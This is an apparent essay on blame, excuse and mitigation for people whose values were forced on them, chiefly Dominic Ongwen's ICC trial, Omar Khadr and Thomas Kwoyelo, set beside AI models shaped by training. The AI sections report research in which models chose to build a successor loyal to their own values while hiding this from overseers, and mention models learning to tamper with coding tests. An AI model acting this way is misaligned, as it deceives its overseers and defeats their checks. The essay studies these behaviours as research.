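# Child soldiers, brainwashing and coercive upbringing as precedents for judging AI systems with harmful trained goals

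## Excuses, mitigation and how a model gets its goals

Some people who do serious wrong, including child soldiers, kidnapped converts and adults who grew up under severe abuse, act on values that others forced on them. Courts and moral philosophers have long disputed whether such people deserve full blame, less blame or none. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence, because the training developers use to build language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own) sometimes leaves a model disposed to do harm.

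Dominic Ongwen is one of the human examples. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan guerrilla group, abducted him as a child. He rose to command one of its brigades, and in 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him of murder, rape, torture and other serious crimes.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a small language model from scratch, including one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the writing about AI removed. They then gave the models invented dilemmas. In one, the model must design its own successor. It can pass on the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who check. Across thousands of such questions, the version trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option more often than the version trained on filtered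 text.

Ongwen did not choose his captors, just as a model does not choose its training text. Yet he gave his orders as an adult, and the model generated its harmful answers without anyone typing them in. In both cases, the conduct comes from something in the agent that originated outside it. But the Lord's Resistance Army took children to make them fighters, whereas the people who wrote novels and research papers about dangerous AI were not trying to influence any model.

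### Four replies to an accusation

*Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, an essay on the theory of defenses, begins with a friend asking a man why he hit someone. If he answers that the other man was strangling him, he offers a justification, arguing that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. If he answers that the other man had needled him all afternoon until he lost his temper, he offers an excuse. He grants that hitting was wrong but denies that he is to blame, since most people would understand the reaction.

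An exemption concerns the agent rather than the act. A two-year-old who hits someone needs no excuse, because a small child is not a proper target of blame. An adult can be exempt temporarily, for instance when a new medicine leaves him with no idea what he is doing. Mitigation is a reason for less blame or a lighter sentence, but the person is still guilty. A father who snaps and hits someone after a week without sleep has done wrong and is to blame, but his friends will probably blame him less.

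Lawyers often use "excuse" loosely to include exemptions. The essay separates the two, using the example of a woman who kills a partner after years of abuse. She might argue that she had to kill him to protect herself, which is a justification, that his abuse provoked her, which is an excuse, or that it had made her mentally ill, which is an exemption. Even if illness would make acquittal easier, she may prefer to plead provocation because it lets her maintain that she was reasonable. Similarly, people who plead that captors or parents made them what they are may escape blame, but their plea treats their convictions as an injury.

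Philosophers draw the same line between excuse and exemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces it to P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment" and to Gary Watson, who supplied the labels. For Strawson, to resent someone is to demand that they show other people due regard. A person who knocked you over by accident has an excuse, since he never ignored that demand. It makes no sense to make the demand of an exempt agent, and other people may instead treat him as someone to manage, cure or train. Strawson exempted some people whose unusually bad early circumstances had left them with no moral sense. Philosophers have therefore recognized a ruined upbringing as a possible ground for exemption for more than sixty years, though it has had very little influence on the verdicts of criminal courts.

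### The short list that courts accept

Courts accept only a short list of reasons for withholding blame. The main excuses are duress and provocation, and the main exemptions are infancy and insanity. Duress covers someone who commits a crime because of a present threat of death or serious injury, but for most of the history of English law, a person charged with murder could not plead it.

All of these routes depend on the condition or situation of the accused at the time of the act. The legal philosopher Hart described excusing conditions this way in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, and gave as examples a person who is unconscious and a person who is mistaken about what his movements will bring about. None of these routes is open to a prisoner of war who makes propaganda for his captors after they have worked on him until he sincerely adopted their cause. He is a sane adult, he knows what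 he is doing, and nobody is threatening him when he speaks.

Robinson (2011), in *Are We Responsible for Who We Are?*, argues that the traditional theory of excuses does not cover an indoctrinated offender, because it requires a failure of understanding or self-control at the time of the offense and he shows neither. The practical aims of punishment don't support excusing him either, since such a defense could weaken deterrence and let dangerous people go free. Robinson does see one argument for excusing him. The public felt considerable sympathy for Richard Tenneson, a prisoner of war whose captors had indoctrinated him. If ordinary people regularly excuse such offenders, courts that convict them may lose some of their moral authority.

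Morse raises a more basic objection in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness*, arguing that causing someone to act is not the same as compelling them, and that a cause alone is no excuse. A kind upbringing, for example, helps to cause a kind act, but nobody thinks it forced the act. If causes were enough to excuse, nobody would ever be to blame for anything. In *Severe Environmental Deprivation (aka RSB)* (2011), Morse considered the proposal that courts should excuse offenders who grew up in extreme deprivation. No jurisdiction had adopted it, and Morse thought none should.

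Morse's argument defeats the broad claim that a terrible past excuses wrongdoing. It is weaker against the narrower claim that coercive indoctrination (implanting beliefs and values through captivity, threats, isolation and dependence) is special because it takes away a fair chance to resist. *Conceptualizing Coercive Indoctrination in Moral and Legal Philosophy* argues that the offender is excused because he does not know his act is wrong, and that his ignorance is excused because coercion or manipulation gave him no fair opportunity to avoid it. On this account, legislators could widen existing defenses such as insanity instead of creating a wholly new one.

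Ken Levy (2026) is more cautious in *Should American Criminal Law Recognize Coercive Indoctrination as a Mitigating Factor?* He thinks indoctrinated offenders typically knew better, so they rarely qualify for a full excuse. But he argues that they are less culpable because their implanted values compete with what they know.

Such a history can count most in mitigation. A verdict on a given charge is all or nothing. This is true even when provocation reduces murder to manslaughter, as it often does, because provocation is a complete defense to murder that leaves the accused guilty of the lesser crime. A sentence can vary by degrees, and a judge may weigh a very wide range of factors in setting it, so a childhood that gives no defense at trial can still shorten the sentence.

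### Present make-up and past history

The legal dispute rests on a philosophical one about whether a person's past matters to responsibility in its own right. The structural view holds that responsibility depends only on what an agent is like when acting, not on how the agent became that way. Harry Frankfurt's standard illustration compares two drug addicts who both crave and take the drug, though one is glad to have the craving and the other hates it. Frankfurt holds that only the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he acts on a desire that he endorses. How he acquired the craving, or came to endorse it, does not matter. On this view, a bad childhood matters only through the damage that remains. If it left someone without normative competence, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and govern one's conduct by them, that lack counts just as much as it would in someone born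 without the ability. Courts take roughly this approach, and the indoctrinated prisoner easily meets the structural conditions for responsibility.

On the historical view, how an agent acquired its values can itself make it more or less responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza imagine a person who endorses his own desires because brainwashers made the two agree. They conclude that he is not responsible for what he then does, since the psychological process behind it is not his own. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, defends the weaker claim that history alone can never cancel responsibility but can reduce it, because people who had no hand in forming their characters have less control over what follows from them. Someone who has had years to examine and revise the values that others gave him has more control, and so more responsibility, much as a child does while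 growing up. (Cyr calls his position a form of structuralism, because he thinks an agent's present make-up is enough for some responsibility. It still counts as a historical view as defined here, since the past affects how much.) Fischer and Ravizza's position would support a complete defense for the indoctrinated prisoner. Cyr's would support mitigation, and less of it the longer the prisoner had lived with his new values. Both positions must account for the fact that nobody chooses their first values.

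### What an act reveals and what it deserves

Judging that an act reveals a person's values is different from judging that the person deserves blame or punishment for it. Watson calls the first judgment "attributability" and uses "accountability" for the practice of making demands and imposing sanctions. If a commander burns a village because he believes in his cause, the villagers who call him cruel are right, whatever happened to him as a child. Whether it is fair to imprison him is a separate question. Accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes the wrongdoer to harsh treatment, which may be unfair if his circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn the standards he broke.

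Attributionists, among them T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, hold that blame is appropriate when an act expresses a person's own judgment about what matters, even if bad circumstances shaped that judgment. If they are right, a coercive upbringing reduces blame much less than most people suppose.

The distinction is also useful for AI models. A harmful answer can be good evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, and a developer can act on that evidence by retraining or withdrawing the model without deciding whether it deserves blame or punishment.

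### Where a model's goals can come from

A language model gets its goals through training rather than from code that engineers write. *The persona selection model*, a short explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" in this way. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a longer account, compares it to an author. To continue a story well, a model must keep track of what the characters want, so pretraining teaches it to imitate a vast range of characters, including the sinister machines of science fiction.

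The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows how much this stage can matter. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the version trained with most writing about AI removed. The researchers also added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the training data. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate to 51%, and documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%.

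On a separate set of questions that the invented documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still had a large effect. The models also chose between two printed options, which tests how a model predicts an AI assistant would act but does not show that it has a goal it would pursue over days of work. The experiment does show that pretraining text can influence a model's conduct before anyone has tried to give it a character.

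Developers follow pretraining with fine-tuning, often called post-training, which is further training on selected examples or rewards. Tice and colleagues used about two million example conversations, then 270,000 pairs of responses with the better one marked. This reduced the effects of pretraining but did not eliminate them. When the researchers instructed the fine-tuned models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version pretrained with the good examples selected the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version pretrained on ordinary text. Oddly, the version pretrained with the bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, so bad examples in pretraining do not always make the final model worse.

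Fine-tuning can also work through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. But training strengthens whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the developers intended. For example, if a model can pass a coding test by tampering with it, the model may learn to tamper with tests.

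Developers also try to shape a model's values on purpose. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, describes fine-tuning meant to give a model stable traits, values and manners. But training can affect much more than the behavior it targets. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct led to broad, though uneven, harmful behavior.

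The word "goal" is ambiguous here. Marks and colleagues attribute goals to the assistant character that a model plays, as one might to Hamlet, but warn that it is risky to attribute them to the underlying model. Anthropic leaves open whether fine-tuning gives a model aims beyond producing plausible text. In the modest sense needed here, a model has a harmful goal if it reliably favors actions that lead to a certain harmful result.

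Having a goal in that sense does not make something a proper target of blame. A chess program favors moves that lead to checkmate, and nobody resents it for winning. A trained model is therefore comparable to someone like Ongwen only if it is the kind of thing that people can properly blame. In that case, the way it got its goals may excuse it or count in mitigation. Otherwise it is exempt from blame and needs no excuse.

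## Dominic Ongwen: abducted as a child, convicted as a commander

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Dominic Ongwen was the first defendant there who had been a victim of an international crime, and the first to plead mental disease or duress. The judges had to decide how much to blame him for what he did as a commander in the violent group that had held him since he was about nine. They gave his childhood considerable weight when sentencing him, but none in reaching the verdict.

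### From schoolboy to commander

In 1987, fighters from Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) abducted Ongwen on his way to primary school in northern Uganda. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the LRA abducted at least 25,000 Ugandan children, mainly to use them as soldiers or force them to marry its commanders.

The ICC's *Sentence* (2021), in which the trial judges set Ongwen's punishment, gives the fullest account of his early years. A teacher remembered him as an active pupil who enjoyed the arts. Joe Kakanyero, whom the LRA abducted on the same morning, called him calm and well behaved. Their testimony provides some evidence of his prior self, meaning the character and values he had before others imposed new ones.

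Kakanyero said that on the fourth day the group reached a "training wing", where instructors beat the boys and taught them to march, dodge bullets and assemble a gun. The boys also saw a recaptured escapee killed, which their captors called a lesson to anyone else who wanted to leave. Ongwen told the court that his captors forced him to slaughter people, hang their intestines on a tree and eat beans mixed with their blood, and that he collapsed. The judges noted that Ongwen's account broadly matched Kakanyero's.

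At first Ongwen was too young for battle and did chores for a commander. A friend from those years recalled that they played cards and talked about the threats they lived under, but saw no way out. Around 1991, another captive told Ongwen that his parents had been killed, and he cried.

In 1996, when Ongwen was about 18, the LRA made him a cadet officer. One of the men who had trained him testified that he earned the promotion through his experience as a soldier, but also that the LRA wanted to encourage him to stay. That August, Ongwen abducted the witness the court calls P-0101, raped her the same day and made her his so-called wife. By July 2002 he was a major commanding a battalion in the LRA's Sinia brigade, and he later led the whole brigade.

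The trial covered only the period from 1 July 2002, when the court's jurisdiction begins, to the end of 2005. The court convicted Ongwen of 61 crimes (ICC, 2024). Many arose from attacks on four camps for displaced civilians, in which more than 130 people died. He helped plan the first attack and took part in it, and he ordered the other three. His brigade abducted children under 15 and made them fight. He held seven women and girls captive in his household as forced wives and servants.

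He was therefore about 24 when the charged period began, and had spent some fifteen years in the LRA. According to an article in The Conversation published after his appeal, he admitted at trial that he had carried out the acts, but not that he was guilty. His lawyers also disputed the extent of his responsibility for the attacks. But the argument that a man with his past should not be convicted rested on the two defenses, one an exemption and the other an excuse.

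### The plea of mental disease

Article 31(1)(a) of the Rome Statute exempts a person from criminal responsibility if, at the time of the act, a mental disease or defect destroyed their capacity to appreciate the unlawfulness or nature of their conduct, or their capacity to control it so that it complied with the law. Terrible values don't count as a disease, and a disorder doesn't qualify if it only weakens the person's judgment or begins after the crime.

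The defense relied mainly on two Ugandan psychiatrists, Professor Ovuga and Dr Akena, who diagnosed Ongwen with severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and a dissociative disorder, which disrupts a person's memory or sense of identity. The dissociative disorder mattered most for the legal test because someone who gives an order in a dissociated state may have little control over what he is doing, while a depressed commander usually knows that he is ordering a massacre.

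The judges refused to rely on the two psychiatrists because they had both treated Ongwen and assessed him for the court. Those roles conflict, since a forensic expert has to doubt what the defendant says. The psychiatrists also relied too heavily on their interviews with him and did not deal properly with the possibility that he was faking. In a further report for the sentencing, Ovuga wrote that clients tell the truth unless they have a sociopathic personality disorder, a claim the judges called "entirely incredible".

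Another expert, Professor de Jong, had also concluded that Ongwen was mentally ill. But de Jong had examined him during the trial to assess his condition at that time, and the judges would not infer from this what his state of mind had been a decade or more earlier.

The judges accepted the evidence of three other experts, who found no mental disease or defect at the time of the crimes. They also considered the accounts of fighters who had lived alongside him for long periods and of seven women he had held captive at various times over some twenty years, none of whom described anything that looked like a symptom. Finally, they reasoned that careful planning of complex operations is incompatible with a mental disorder.

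That last step claims too much, because people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder make complicated plans all the time, and a captive may not notice that the man who holds her is depressed. But the evidence is strong on the Statute's test. A man who compares the advantages of different targets, chooses the fighters and reports the result by radio has not lost the capacity to understand or control what he does. The plea would probably have failed even if the defense psychiatrists were right about Ongwen's depression and trauma.

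### The plea of duress

Duress under Article 31(1)(d) requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or someone else. The threat must cause the crime. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and he must not intend a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. Unlike the old English rule on murder, the Statute does not rule out duress as a defence to killing.

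The threat must be present and real because the excuse depends on the choice the accused faces when he acts. If a commander will shoot a soldier for refusing to burn a house, the soldier can refuse only by dying. He is free to refuse if the commander made the threat years ago and would no longer carry it out.

Ongwen's lawyers argued that Kony's punishments and spiritual practices kept him under duress throughout his time in the LRA. The word "continuing" in the Statute gives this argument some support, since a standing rule that escapees be killed threatens everyone every day. The judges therefore had to ask what would have happened to Ongwen between 2002 and 2005 if he had refused to commit the crimes.

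The judges found that Ongwen faced no prospect of death or serious harm. He often acted independently and even contested Kony's orders. This counted heavily against him, because each time he disobeyed safely he showed that he could refuse. He also had a realistic chance to leave, as other senior commanders did, but he stayed and rose in rank during the years covered by the charges. He committed some of the crimes in private, where no threat could have influenced him.

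The evidence about Kony's orders concerns a senior officer and does not show that a new captive could have refused anything. A boy whom the LRA forced to kill in 1987 would have had a strong case for duress. By 2002 the LRA no longer needed to threaten Ongwen to get him to do what it wanted. In general, the more completely captors change someone's values, the less they have to threaten him, and the weaker his plea of duress becomes. The indoctrinated prisoner of war discussed earlier has the same difficulty.

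The court's rules also allow judges to reduce a sentence for duress that falls short of a full defense, for example because the accused did more harm than the threat required. But the judges held that even partial duress requires a threat of death or serious harm, and they had found none, so they rejected duress as mitigation too. They also rejected the claim that Ongwen had acted with substantially diminished mental capacity, because they had found him in full possession of his faculties.

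### A childhood "not central to the issue"

In their discussion of duress, the trial judges wrote that Ongwen's childhood experience in the LRA was "not central to the issue". That is reasonable for duress, because whether anyone was threatening him in 2004 does not depend on what happened to him in 1987. The problem is that neither defense made his upbringing central, so it had no effect on the verdict. An earlier article in The Conversation criticized the court for sharply separating the child victim from the adult perpetrator.

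On appeal, his lawyers argued that he had remained a child soldier. They drew on testimony about the psychology of child soldiering from a defense expert, the retired Ugandan major Pollar Awich. The court cannot try anyone for acts committed before the age of 18, and the defense suggested that Ongwen had lacked the maturity to form criminal intent whatever his age. The defense treated this as part of the plea of mental disease.

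The appeals judges rejected the argument in December 2022. They agreed that he had been the victim of a serious crime and that his early years in the LRA had caused him great suffering, but held that being a victim did not give him a defense of duress or mental disease. The age limit did not protect him either, because it depends on age at the time of the crime and he was an adult throughout the charged period.

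A harder criticism is that the judges asked whether Ongwen was ill and whether anyone was threatening him, but not how the LRA had formed his sense of right and wrong. His counsel, Krispus Ayena Odongo, had raised the point when he opened the defense case. *Dominic Ongwen, the imperfect poster child of the ICC* reports that he described a child "made in the bush with no mind of his own". This claim about moral formation could be true even if Ongwen was sane and in no danger when he gave his orders.

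The court did have evidence on the subject from Dr Catherine Abbo, one of the experts the judges trusted, who assessed Ongwen's development from documents. She concluded that he had reached the highest, or "post-conventional", level of moral development. The term comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that young children judge conduct mostly by what gets punished, and most adults by the rules and expectations of their group. People at the post-conventional level can use general principles to criticize those rules. Abbo thought that good experiences in early childhood had made Ongwen resilient and that he had matured "against all odds".

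If she was right, he had normative competence, and his counsel was wrong to claim that he had no mind of his own. The judges reached a similar view when they considered his recruitment of children. They wrote that he knew from experience what abduction does to a child and fully appreciated that it was wrong.

But Abbo's finding is weaker than it first appears. Kohlberg believed that most adults never reach the post-conventional level, so it would be surprising if a man who grew up in the LRA had, and documents are thin evidence that he did. Kohlberg's scheme also grades how people reason, not what they care about. Abbo herself added that Ongwen seemed not to have fully exercised his flexible moral reasoning before he became a top commander, and she thought that his daily traumatic experiences had affected his brain development.

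Her evidence is therefore consistent with a more modest defense argument. Ongwen may have been able to see that his acts were wrong, but he had spent most of his life among people who rewarded him for ignoring that. On Levy's account, such a conflict between knowledge and implanted values would make him less culpable without fully excusing him.

*Zero-Sum Failure* (2025) offers the need to punish sexual violence as another explanation for why the trial largely ignored Ongwen's double status as victim and perpetrator. For similar cases, the paper proposes two separate prosecutions, one for sexual and gender-based crimes and one for the remaining charges. Defenses based on the accused's history as a child soldier would be allowed only in the second.

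Such a split makes some sense for duress, because a commander may face threats on the battlefield and none at home, but much less for moral formation. If the LRA deprived Ongwen of a fair chance to develop decent values, those include values about how to treat women as much as how to treat enemy civilians. Victims of sexual violence may have good reasons to want a trial that doesn't dwell on the childhood of the man who raped them, but those reasons don't make him more responsible for the rapes.

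### Would he have done it without the abduction?

At the sentencing hearing, Ongwen's lawyers argued that he would not have committed the crimes if his individual circumstances had been different. The victims' lawyers rejected the suggestion that he probably would not have committed them without the abduction. They argued that he would not have committed them if he had escaped, or if he had behaved differently once he held power. The prosecution accepted that the abduction justified a shorter sentence but denied that it directly diminished his responsibility.

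The defense and the victims could both be right about what would have happened. If Ongwen had reached school safely that morning, he would very probably not have commanded an LRA brigade, and if he had left the LRA in 2001, he would not have attacked the camps in 2004. The crimes depended on both the abduction and his later decisions. Morse's argument about causation implies that the defense claim does not excuse him on its own. The moral question is whether the abduction took away a fair chance to choose differently.

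The judges looked at other captives' lives for evidence that Ongwen had a chance to choose differently. The LRA had abducted a great many children, some younger than Ongwen, and only a small minority rose as steeply and purposefully as he did. The judges thought fairness to the others required them to say so, because those captives had made different choices, often in very similar circumstances.

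This comparison is good evidence against the idea that an LRA childhood inevitably produces a man like Ongwen. But the rarity of his career proves less than the judges implied. Any army has few brigade commanders, so most abductees would have stayed in the lower ranks even if all of them had wanted promotion. The people who left the LRA are stronger evidence, especially the senior commanders, because they show that someone in a position like his could leave.

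Comparing Ongwen with the abductees who left makes a complete excuse hard to defend, but it does not settle how much blame he deserves, because he may not have had as good a chance as they did. Children differ in temperament, in how their captors treat them and in what they have left to go home to, so the same training may work on one boy and not another for reasons that neither controls. A boy who is good at soldiering also gets more rewards for it, as the testimony about Ongwen's first promotion suggests.

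### How the judges arrived at 25 years

The victims' lawyers asked for life imprisonment, and the prosecution asked for at least 20 years but less than 30. The defense asked for the time Ongwen had already served, or at most 10 years, on the understanding that he would go through the reconciliation rituals of the Acholi people of northern Uganda.

The judges held that the Statute gave them no power to make traditional rituals part of a sentence. They also doubted that the victims wanted this. A lawyer for some of the victims said that any ceremony should come only after reparations, and only if Ongwen sincerely asked for forgiveness. The judges heard no remorse from him and thought he had spoken almost entirely about his own suffering.

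The Statute requires a separate term for each crime and then a joint sentence for all of them. The judges gave Ongwen 8 years for each count of pillaging and destruction of property. They gave 14 years each for crimes such as attacking civilians, attempted murder, and the torture and enslavement of people during the attacks on the camps. They gave 20 years each for murder, persecution, rape, sexual slavery, forced marriage and the conscription of children.

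The judges had already reduced these figures because of his childhood. They agreed with the prosecution that it justified taking off roughly a third, depending on the crime. A 20-year term therefore implies a starting point of about 30 years, the longest fixed term the Statute allows.

The judges did not clearly explain what the one-third reduction was for. They called Ongwen a fully responsible adult with a high degree of culpability, so a third seems like a lot. They reduced it partly out of compassion for what he had endured, including the loss of his parents and his schooling. But they also cited his socialization in an extremely violent environment, which sounds like a reason to blame him less. A reduction for the shaping of his values might also support a lighter judgment of someone whose values others had shaped painlessly, but a reduction out of compassion for suffering would not.

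The second explanation fits Cyr's view that an agent's history can reduce his responsibility, but that the reduction shrinks the longer he has had to revise his values. Ongwen had been an adult for about six years when the charged period began, which would limit the reduction. But he had spent all of those years inside the group that had formed him, where he had little reason to question its values and his career depended on them.

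The judges had to set a joint sentence of between 20 and 30 years, or life. They said that the gravity of the crimes would have justified life imprisonment if not for his history. *ICC Sentences LRA Leader to 25 Years* gives the same explanation. The judges wanted him to have a concrete prospect of rebuilding his life outside the LRA, and thought that a possible review after 25 years of a life sentence was too uncertain to provide one. But they refused a defense request to credit his time as an LRA captive as if it were detention.

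Judges Schmitt and Kovács sentenced Ongwen to 25 years. Judge Pangalangan would have imposed 30, although The Elephant (2021) reports that he agreed with their reasoning about the abduction and the gravity of the crimes. All three rejected life imprisonment. Their disagreement shows that the principle of mitigation does little by itself to determine the length of a sentence.

### The appeal, reparations and Ongwen's present status

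The ICC's Appeals Chamber said that deciding the right penalty for a perpetrator who had also been a victim was a novel issue. In December 2022 it upheld the 25-year sentence, with Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza dissenting in part. A year later, the court transferred Ongwen to Norway to serve it. The sentence counts from 4 January 2015, when he surrendered to an armed group in the Central African Republic. It runs until January 2040, when he will be in his early sixties. The court can consider releasing him earlier once he has served two thirds of it, in September 2031.

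In February 2024 the trial judges also ordered reparations of about 52.4 million euros for 49,772 victims. Each victim is to receive a symbolic 750 euros, and most of the rest is for collective rehabilitation. Ongwen appealed, and the Appeals Chamber upheld the order in April 2025. He is liable for the full amount but has no means to pay it, so the court's Trust Fund for Victims has to try to raise the money. Former child soldiers of the Sinia brigade are among those entitled to reparations. Ongwen cannot claim anything from the court for his own abduction, because it happened fifteen years before the court's jurisdiction began.

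## Age limits and the prosecution of child soldiers

Article 26 of the Rome Statute denies the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over anyone who was under 18 at the time of the alleged crime. It did not protect Dominic Ongwen, because he was over 18 at the time of the crimes he was charged with. Other rules about child soldiers set different age limits because they serve different purposes.

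### The age rules and what each one does

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or to use them in hostilities. That rule applies to commanders and does not address whether a 14-year-old fighter is to blame for what he does. It also leaves a gap, because a commander who enlists a willing 16-year-old does not commit this war crime, and the ICC cannot try the 16-year-old if he then kills prisoners. A protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, in force since 2002, partly closes the gap by prohibiting armed groups other than national armies from recruiting anyone under 18.

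The Convention also requires countries to set a minimum age of criminal responsibility. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the experts who monitor the Convention, asked for a minimum of at least 12 in 2007 and recommended at least 14 in 2019. A state cannot hold a child below its minimum age criminally responsible, so this rule comes closest to an exemption. A child above the minimum can still face a juvenile court.

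The Special Court for Sierra Leone could try offenders from the age of 15. The UN and the country's government created it in 2002, after a civil war in which every side used children. While they were planning it, the Coalition to Stop the Use of Child Soldiers, in *Sierra Leone* (2000), urged them to prioritize prosecuting recruiters over child soldiers. Human Rights Watch, in its own *Sierra Leone* (2000), wanted the court to spend its limited resources on adults.

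The first prosecutor, David Crane, never used his power to charge children. Crane (2008), in *Prosecuting Children in Times of Conflict*, explained that his office had decided early on that nobody between 15 and 18 had a sufficiently blameworthy state of mind to commit war crimes in that setting. He added that there were too many violent children to prosecute, and that the court existed to try those who bore the greatest responsibility, the people who planned and directed the atrocities.

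Of Crane's reasons, only the claim about state of mind concerns blame, and it is the least convincing because it covers a whole age group without exception. The other reasons would justify not prosecuting even a 17-year-old who was fully to blame.

### Blameless, or only outside this court's reach?

The wording of Article 26 of the International Criminal Court's statute favors reading it as a limit on whom the court can try, not as a statement that people under 18 are not to blame for war crimes, because it concerns jurisdiction rather than responsibility. Article 31 separately lists grounds for excluding responsibility, such as mental disease and duress, and youth is not one of them.

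The drafting history also supports the narrower reading. In *Jurisdiction Over Minors*, the Caucus on Children's Rights in the ICC, which lobbied the negotiators, reported proposals that set the age of responsibility anywhere from 13 to 21. The Caucus wanted 18, but as a fallback it supported treating the age limit as a question of jurisdiction, which would let governments agree on whom the court could try without agreeing on when children become responsible. Human Rights Watch recommended deleting the draft article on the age of responsibility, because a court that tried only adults would not need one.

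The Caucus also argued that accused children were entitled to specialized juvenile courts aimed mainly at rehabilitation, and that the ICC, which could impose life imprisonment, was the wrong court for them. This argument depends on another court being allowed to try them.

Some evidence supports the broader reading. Article 26 is among the statute's general principles of criminal law, close to the rules on individual responsibility. The Caucus cited a UN expert, Graça Machel, for the claim that children rarely act autonomously when they commit such crimes. In their *Defence Response to the Amici Curiae Observations* (2022), Ongwen's lawyers cited a commentary on the statute that links the age limit to maturity, and maturity to the surroundings an offender grew up in.

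Article 26 of the Rome Statute bars the International Criminal Court from trying anyone who was under 18 at the time of the alleged crime. Concern about maturity can explain why the drafters chose such a high age, but it doesn't show that they thought every 17-year-old lacked maturity. There is much better support for reading the article only as a limit on the court's jurisdiction, which leaves open whether a 17-year-old is to blame.

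### Omar Khadr

Article 26 gives no protection in other courts. In July 2002, for example, US forces in Afghanistan captured Omar Khadr, a 15-year-old Canadian, after a firefight in which a grenade killed an American soldier, Sergeant Christopher Speer. Khadr's father, who had ties to al-Qaeda, had placed him with the militants. The United States held Khadr at Guantánamo Bay and charged him before a military commission with murder and other crimes.

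Crane argued that the commission had no jurisdiction over Khadr and that Khadr, like the children of Sierra Leone, had been in surroundings he could not escape. In 2008, the military judge rejected a defense motion based on Khadr's age. In October 2010, Khadr pleaded guilty to five charges, including murder in violation of the law of war. A military jury sentenced him to 40 years, but a plea agreement limited the sentence to eight. He later said he had pleaded guilty because he saw no other way out of Guantánamo, so the plea is weak evidence of what he did and even weaker evidence of how much he was to blame.

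Khadr moved to a Canadian prison in 2012, and a judge released him on bail in 2015. In 2017 the Canadian government apologized for its own conduct and paid him a settlement, reportedly 10.5 million Canadian dollars. Canadian officials had questioned him at Guantánamo although they knew that his guards had deprived him of sleep. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2010 that the questioning violated his rights, partly because of his youth. His age therefore affected how officials should have treated him, but it did not clear him of the charges.

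### Thomas Kwoyelo

Thomas Kwoyelo was just over the age limit when his crimes began. The LRA abducted him in 1987, when he was 12, and he became a mid-level commander. Regional forces captured him in 2009. Uganda had given amnesty to more than 13,500 other LRA members, according to the Institute for Security Studies. But in 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that his trial must proceed because an amnesty could not cover grave international crimes, as International Justice Monitor explains in *Dominic Ongwen & Thomas Kwoyelo*.

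In August 2024, a division of Uganda's High Court convicted Kwoyelo on 44 counts, including murder, rape, torture and enslavement. It acquitted him of three murders and dismissed 31 alternative counts. The crimes ran from March 1993, when he was about 18, to June 2005, according to ICTJ's *Ex-LRA Commander Kwoyelo Given 40 Years in Jail* (2024). In October the court sentenced him to 40 years, with 25 left to serve after his 15 years in custody. He told his lawyers to appeal, the Daily Monitor reported in *Ex-LRA commander Kwoyelo to appeal 40-year sentence* (2024).

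Kwoyelo, like Ongwen, said that the LRA had indoctrinated him and forced him to commit crimes. Lubaale (2025), in *The Conviction and Sentencing of Ex-rebel, Thomas Kwoyelo, 15 Years On*, explains that the court did not consider duress because Ugandan law did not allow it as a defense to serious offenses such as murder. Uganda adopted the Rome Statute's defenses in 2010, too late to apply to his case.

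The court treated Kwoyelo's abduction only as a mitigating factor, along with his remorse and his middling rank. According to DW's *Uganda* (2024), one of the judges said he avoided the death penalty partly because he was recruited young. *An appraisal of the Kwoyelo judgment at the international crimes division* (Nortje and Nanyunja, 2025) objects that Kwoyelo's and Ongwen's trials mostly disregarded their past as child soldiers. That criticism is fair about the verdicts but less fair about the sentences.

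Ongwen held a higher rank than Kwoyelo and the ICC convicted him on more counts, yet he received only 25 years to Kwoyelo's 40. Lubaale attributes part of the difference to the two courts' sentencing laws, and the terms for individual crimes support this explanation. Kwoyelo received 10 years for each count of pillaging, close to Ongwen's 8, but 40 for each murder, twice Ongwen's 20, according to *Former Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) Commander Thomas Kwoyelo Sentenced to 40 Years' Imprisonment* (Uganda's Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions, 2024). The Ugandan judges could have imposed death, which the ICC cannot. Both courts treated a childhood in captivity as mitigation, but the final sentences depended heavily on each court's starting point.

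The Ugandan court also ordered the government to compensate Kwoyelo's victims. As Reuters reported in *Uganda's court orders government to pay LRA war crime victims* (2024), he had no money, and the court held that atrocities on this scale showed a failure by the state. The state had arguably also failed Kwoyelo when he was 12, but he received nothing because the reparations were for the victims of his crimes.

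### Drumbl's objection to the faultless child soldier

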